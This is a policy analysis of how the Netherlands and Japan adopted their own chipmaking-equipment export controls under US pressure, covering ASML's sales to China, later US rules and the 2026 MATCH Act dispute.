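Schreinemacher refused to copy the American rules, but she probably could not have copied them in full anyway. Allen and Goldston found that EU members have no equivalent of the US Entity List, the American blacklist of foreign companies, and must use sanctions law to target a particular firm. The allies they surveyed also restrict services only where weapons of mass destruction are involved, so a Dutch version of the American "US person" rule had no obvious legal basis. In 2026 the Dutch government itself said that country neutrality and case-by-case review follow from the EU regulation.

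### What the Dutch asked for in the talks

Her best-known refusal appeared in the newspaper NRC on 18 November 2022: "The Netherlands will not copy the American measures one-to-one," as translated by The Japan Times (2022). According to WorldECR, she added that the United States could not simply impose such changes and that the Dutch took part in the talks "in a sovereign way", because "the Americans need us too". She also expected that the two sides could reach a deal within months, so she was objecting to the terms rather than rejecting a deal.

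Four days later Koekkoek asked Schreinemacher in parliament whether it was wise for the Netherlands to take a first step towards the United States. Schreinemacher replied that she saw any restriction as a Dutch decision about Dutch security, according to the Tweede Kamer's record of the question time, *Vragenuur*. The South China Morning Post's *Netherlands won’t summarily agree to US export restrictions on China* reports that in January 2023 she called the American worries justified but still would not "summarily" accept the new rules.

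Wopke Hoekstra, the foreign minister, kept a lower profile. On 20 December, he and Schreinemacher replied to Hammelburg and colleagues that the Netherlands makes its own assessment on export control. In the debate the next day, he called himself her "ultimate sidekick" and left semiconductors to her.

All of this is on the record, but ministers also talk tough in public while they bargain. There is less evidence from inside the talks. According to Martina's source and Politico's account, the Dutch wanted the controls to have a national security purpose and no text that singled out China. Van Gerven found the second demand strange, since the Wassenaar Arrangement does not single out any country. Its founding document rules that out, so the reported demand makes sense only if Washington was asking for something unusual. Neither account mentions a Dutch demand that The Hague, not Washington,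 should issue the licences.

The Dutch preference for national measures is easier to establish from later conduct than from the Dutch control list itself. The Dutch government has objected in Washington to the extraterritorial reach of the proposed MATCH Act. The list is weaker evidence because the Americans had asked for one. The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China’s Access* reports that the White House pressed the allies to pass their own restrictions on chipmaking machines. If both sides wanted Dutch rules, the list cannot show who insisted on them.

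Japan took a similar approach with less public argument. It controlled 23 types of equipment under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act and did not name China as the target. Allen and Goldston cite a July 2023 Reuters report that Tokyo would not apply a presumption of denial. Japanese ministers did not publicly refuse as bluntly as Schreinemacher did, so the idea that Japan preferred national rules is mostly an inference from the rules themselves.

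### American pressure in Dutch form?

Van Gerven thought the American threat left the Dutch no choice but to adopt their own controls, "possibly leaving a little wiggle room". *Reinforcing Europe's Technological Sovereignty Through Trade Measures*, an article on EU law, states that the Netherlands acted at the request of the United States. Van der Lugt (2024), in *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, calls the American pressure coercion.

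Both governments denied that the United States had pressured the Netherlands. Rutte did so before his visit to Washington in January 2023, and afterwards the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, said that "we don't push any" of the allies and that they make their own decisions, according to the International Business Times' *U.S. President Biden and Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte meet*. These denials are weak evidence, because neither government had any reason to admit to pressure.

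Eleven weeks after telling parliament that no change of policy was at issue, Schreinemacher wrote that new controls were necessary. She cited technological developments and the geopolitical context, and added that talks with international partners had also shown the need for controls. American pressure very probably explains the timing.

However, Van Gerven overstated the legal threat. He wrote that since the October update any product containing American components might need Washington's approval. Bits&Chips (2023), the magazine he writes for, later noted that the 25% threshold still exempted ASML's machines. The danger in January 2023 was that Washington might write a new rule. The Dutch also had some leverage, because the American controls would not work without ASML, as the Clingendael Spectator's *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy* argued.

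Washington seems to have got the Dutch to act without adopting the American system. The Dutch left out many of the American controls, which is the strongest evidence that their measures were not merely American policy in disguise. Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce Department official, listed the gaps for a Senate committee in February 2023, before either ally had published anything. He expected no controls on work by Dutch or Japanese citizens for advanced Chinese fabs, no blacklists of companies, and no special controls on China's own production of chipmaking equipment. Dutch and Japanese firms would still be able to sell things that their American competitors could not. Allen and Goldston endorsed his list two years later.

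### The complaint from Europe

Some Europeans objected that the Dutch government had bypassed the European Union, which has exclusive power over external trade. Duchâtel, who directs international studies at the Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, called the objection unfounded. Member states issue export licences themselves, even for goods on the EU's common list, and EU law lets them add their own controls. Schreinemacher had likewise told Dassen in November 2022 that the Commission had no authority to act because export control is a national power.

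They were right about the law, but Koekkoek's objection was about bargaining power. She argued that the Netherlands was weak on its own against Washington and should negotiate as part of a European front. Schreinemacher replied that if the Dutch put DUV into a common European negotiating package and Europe then gave the technology away in talks with the United States, the Netherlands would be even worse off. Germany was part of ASML's supply network but did not have the technology itself. Schreinemacher was protecting Dutch economic interests from the country's European partners as well as from Washington.

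Those partners had their own interests at stake. CEPA noted that Dutch restrictions would affect the German firms Zeiss and Trumpf, which supply crucial parts for ASML's machines. It also noted that Rutte had opened talks with Germany and France. When Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's trade commissioner, called for a common approach after the March letter, Schreinemacher repeated that "it is a national competence".

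Duchâtel also reported the complaint that the Dutch were using European export controls, which exist to keep goods from military users, to help the United States hold back China's whole chip industry. He conceded that Sullivan's stated aim of "as large of a lead as possible" gave the complaint some force. But he replied that no one can verify what a Chinese buyer does with advanced chips, so even a small military share of the market puts the rest under suspicion. That argument justifies checking each sale, which is all the Dutch order requires on paper, but it is less clear that it justifies refusing every sale.

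Duchâtel worried that if the Netherlands kept its controls national, China could retaliate against it alone, and in February 2023 he saw no sign that the Dutch would seek European backing. In the March letter, the government promised to seek it. Schreinemacher had told parliament in December that too few member states had supported a common European list. She regretted the lack of one because each country now had its own list.

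## How was the understanding carried out, and has it held?

Japan and the Netherlands carried out the understanding by adding equipment to their own control lists. Japan published its additions on 23 May 2023. The Netherlands followed with an order dated 23 June, which does not mention the talks, the United States or China.

| | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 September 2023 | 23 July 2023 |
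| Size of the list | Six equipment entries, plus related software and technology | 23 types of equipment |
| Lithography | Immersion scanners with a maximum overlay value of 1.50 nanometres or less | Immersion scanners |
| Other equipment | Three kinds of deposition machine; protective films for EUV photomasks and the machines that make them | Cleaning, deposition, annealing, etching and inspection machines, among others |
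| Destinations | Everywhere outside the EU | Everywhere, with simpler licensing for 42 countries and regions, not including China |

Overlay measures how accurately a scanner places a new pattern on top of one it has already printed. A smaller value is better, and overlay matters most when a fab builds fine features through several exposures. The Dutch threshold covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later models but not the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

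CSIS's March 2023 inference matches these lists fairly well, including in placing the line just below immersion machines. The order published in the Staatscourant also covers specially designed parts, which Allen and Benson had thought likely, and the technology needed to develop, produce or use the listed machines, which is close to the control on know-how they had called speculative. They did not foresee the overlay test. They had also expected the allies to treat Chinese-owned fabs in China differently from foreign-owned ones there. The order makes no such distinction, although the minister can make it when judging applications. The January terms may still have differed from the published rules, since the governments had five months to change them.

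### Where the allied rules were looser

The Dutch order has no equivalent of the American controls on ordinary equipment bound for advanced Chinese fabs. It lets a Dutch company sell any machine not on its list to SMIC's most advanced fab as freely as to a maker of basic appliance chips.

The order has no clause on servicing, but much servicing involves exports that it does cover, such as specially designed spare parts or controlled technical data leaving the Netherlands. On a plain reading, a Dutch engineer who repairs a scanner in China with parts already there, and passes on no controlled technology, needs no licence under the order. An American engineer doing the same job in an advanced fab would need a US licence.

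The American rules also restricted parts for Chinese companies trying to build their own chipmaking machines. Dutch members of parliament noticed that the Dutch rules lacked a similar restriction in May 2023, when KMWE, an Eindhoven supplier to ASML, opened a plant in China. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Brekelmans en Klink* (2023), ministers answered that the new measures did not cover KMWE's production and that the government could not stop a Dutch company from opening a factory abroad. It could require a licence only for controlled goods, technology or know-how that the company exported to that factory.

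### What the delay cost

Dutch licensing began seven months after the Washington talks. Even then, the government licensed ASML to ship the newly listed machines until the end of 2023, although it partly revoked one of those licences shortly before the year ended.

ASML's sales to China rose from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023, although Wennink had forecast in January that they would stay flat. China's share of the company's machine sales was 8% in the first quarter, 24% in the second, 46% in the third and 39% in the fourth. The share peaked around the date when licensing began, and some of the increase probably came from customers rushing to buy before then.

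The sales totals cannot show how much of China's buying was a rush to beat the licensing deadline, because they combine the restricted models with dry machines and older immersion machines that any Chinese fab making ordinary chips could still buy. They also include sales to foreign-owned fabs in China. ASML said most of the 2023 deliveries filled orders from 2022 or earlier, which it could meet because customers elsewhere had postponed theirs. Chinese buyers may have placed those orders because they feared controls, but the January understanding came later and could not have prompted them. A rush to beat the deadline also would not, by itself, explain why China's share rose to 49% in the first half of 2024, after the deadline had passed.

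ASML's January 2024 estimate is a better guide to the effect of the delay. The company expected the Dutch and American controls together to affect 10 to 15% of its China sales, which would be roughly €0.7 to €1.1 billion of the 2023 total. The figure is crude, but it suggests that immediate controls would have stopped a modest part of the 2023 surge. Sales figures cannot show how much those particular machines mattered to China's most advanced fabs.

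### Washington reaches past the Dutch list

On 17 October 2023, less than seven weeks after the Dutch order took effect, the US Bureau of Industry and Security lowered the de minimis threshold from 25% to zero for some immersion machines going to Chinese fabs that made advanced logic chips. The Dutch had had reason to fear this kind of rule in January. It covered machines with an overlay value above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, and any controlled American content in them was now enough to require an American licence. ASML therefore needed one to send an NXT:1980i from the Netherlands to such a fab, even though the Dutch government had chosen not to list that machine.

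The rule's zero threshold did not apply to a machine that the exporting country had put on its own control list.

The Dutch government used that exemption eleven months later. Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024) added an entry for immersion machines with the same overlay range, and it came into force on 7 September 2024. From then on ASML applied to the Dutch government for licences to export these machines. The government expected nine applications at first and five a year afterwards, according to the explanatory note. It gave one day's notice of the change, compared with two months in 2023, which left little time for a last rush of shipments. It said the short notice was meant to spare the industry considerable disadvantages.

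The note justifies the extension on the grounds that these machines too can help make advanced chips with military uses. That was equally true in June 2023, when the government left them out. Two members of the liberal party VVD asked the new trade minister, Reinette Klever, what part the United States had played. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America* (2024), she replied that the Netherlands was in close contact with many countries, including the United States, and attributed the change to technological developments. The matching numbers are stronger evidence of US influence than her answer is against it.

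Klever also insisted that the measure controlled exports and did not restrict them, since officials would judge each application on the goods, their declared use and the user. The two systems still differed on this point, because the American rule had carried a presumption of denial. The American rule had applied to a few Chinese fabs, while the Dutch entry applied to every destination outside the EU. Outsiders cannot tell how far the results differed, because Klever declined to give even the number of licences for machine parts going to China.

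On 2 December 2024 the bureau issued a foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment, which it had not done in October 2022. Under the rule, the bureau claimed jurisdiction over foreign-made machines bound for China, or for certain blacklisted Chinese fabs, if they contained a chip made with American technology, as almost every modern machine does. But it exempted shipments from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, on the grounds that they had comparable controls or were expected to adopt them. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia got no exemption.

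This was a mixed result for the Dutch. American law now exempted their exports from American licensing because they had their own control list, but Washington could withdraw the exemption. Six weeks later, on 13 January 2025, the Dutch government signed another extension of its list, as Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025) records.

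### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill that would turn this informal pressure into a deadline. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, requires the Commerce and State Departments to start negotiating with allied supplier countries as soon as it becomes law. Within 60 days they must list the equipment and Chinese facilities to be covered. After 150 days they must certify that the allies have matched the controls or name the countries that have not. They can postpone that date once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps". For any country still named after that, they must establish American jurisdiction over its exports of the listed equipment and refuse licences.

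An ally would have to match much more than the current American rule on older immersion machines:

- It would have to refuse licences for listed equipment going anywhere in China, except to existing fabs that foreign companies own. The list would include all immersion machines "regardless of overlay", so the overlay limits in the Dutch order would no longer matter.
- It would have to stop sales of almost any item to "covered facilities". These include fabs for advanced chips, but also every facility belonging to Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker, whatever it makes.
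- It would have to stop servicing at those facilities. The bill's definition of servicing includes remote diagnosis, software updates and training.

The second of these drops the distinction that the October 2022 rules drew, with some care, between a company's advanced and older facilities. The bill would instead judge many facilities by who owns them.

The Senate's version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), keeps the same deadlines but is somewhat more accommodating. It calls a diplomatic agreement "the best and most sustainable path to alignment" and tells officials to assess positive incentives for allies. Officials would judge each ally separately and could extend American controls only after certifying that diplomacy with that country had failed. The House text separates the allies less strictly, and its servicing ban, as written, could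 reach Dutch engineers even if only Japan fell short.

The two versions also define the equipment differently. Both cover machines that China cannot yet produce in quantity and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The Senate version sets the quantity threshold at 75% of demand from the countries the bill targets, while the House version leaves "high volume" undefined. The House version would expire after five years, and the Senate version has no end date.

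Both would let an ally keep its own licensing system if its policies had "the same practical effect". In principle, the Dutch could therefore leave their order country-neutral on paper and refuse the applications that Washington wanted refused. Meeting that standard for servicing would be harder, because existing allied controls on services are so narrow that the Dutch would probably need a new law, and 240 days is a short time to pass one.

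### The bill's progress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text of the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to the legislation tracker wtfvote.us (*MATCH Act*). In July the bill's supporters moved to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for decades. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described the move as an escalation in the technology rivalry with China. The House passed its own defence bill that month.

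As late as the autumn, the MATCH Act looked unlikely to become law. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026), an article for CEPA, attributes the bill's improved prospects to a November scandal over the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, which strengthened members of Congress who wanted tighter controls. The article lists the MATCH Act among three bills that looked set to go into the defence bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding three export-control bills to the defence bill on 3 December, the last approval that congressional leaders needed. The MATCH Act is very probably one of them. Congress had not yet released the combined text, so it was unclear which version of the allied provisions had survived.

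### The argument over the bill

Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says China cannot make its own chips without these machines and probably will not be able to "for years to come". The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) presents the bill as a way to keep America ahead in AI. The bill texts add two complaints, that adversaries exploit gaps between the controls and that companies compete on unequal terms. Both have a factual basis. A Dutch or Japanese company can lawfully make some sales to advanced Chinese fabs that an American competitor cannot, as Wolf predicted in 2023 and the Dutch order confirms.

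Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, replied that European controls are effective and that there is "no leakage" (Euronews, *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy*, 2026). This does not fully answer the complaint, because leakage suggests that goods get around the rules, whereas the sponsors object mainly to what the rules allow. He also argued that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed."

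The Dutch government objects to the bill on grounds of both sovereignty and substance. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, one of the two members of parliament who had questioned the government about the talks in December 2022, is now trade minister and went to Washington in June 2026 to lobby against it. On 26 November he told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

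Taken literally, the warning goes too far, because both versions as introduced spare existing foreign-owned fabs. But it is nearly right for Chinese customers. The general test covers any machine that China cannot match, and in 2023 no Chinese scanner on the market matched ASML's, not even the dry types. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. That must be close to ASML's entire Chinese business, so it is best read as a worst case.

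ASML argues that a blockade would speed up the development of Chinese equipment, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 that cites the trade paper Digitimes. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but its argument resembles Washington's old worry about backfilling, with Chinese toolmakers filling the gap. The sponsors' response is a provision in the bill that would also cut Chinese toolmakers off from allied parts. The two sides disagree over whether losing those parts would hold Chinese toolmakers back for longer than a guaranteed home market would help them, and neither has published evidence that settles the question.

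The Dutch have changed tactics since 2023. Schreinemacher limited the EU's involvement then, but Sjoerdsma has sought a common European position. On 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers, and several ministers raised the US chip export control bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays Politico. Two days later the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and said he would raise it at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Chen's *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (2026), which cites Reuters.

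*Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), again relaying Reuters, reports that if the bill passes, the Dutch plan to consider countermeasures with the EU and to ask Washington not to enforce it. That request may be realistic, since Reiners expects the White House to have discretion over how strictly it applies the law, and President Donald Trump has wanted good relations with Beijing. But ASML would then depend on each administration's enforcement decisions, which a national list was supposed to prevent.

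The Dutch must also consider how China might retaliate. In April 2026 China issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign extraterritorial controls, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Reiners warns that if ASML stopped servicing machines in China, Beijing might make an example of the Netherlands to deter other countries. Chinese state media have eagerly reported Dutch objections, which explains why so many are quoted but doesn't make the quotations inaccurate.

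Japan's position is much harder to establish. The reports by Xinhua, Quell and People's Daily Online quote no Japanese official on the bill, though its deadline would also apply to Japan. Japan has as much reason to object as the Netherlands, because the bill names cryogenic etching and cobalt deposition tools alongside immersion scanners, and Tokyo Electron and Nikon compete in those markets. Japan also said less than the Netherlands in 2023 and then published the longer control list, so its silence now is poor evidence of either consent or resistance.
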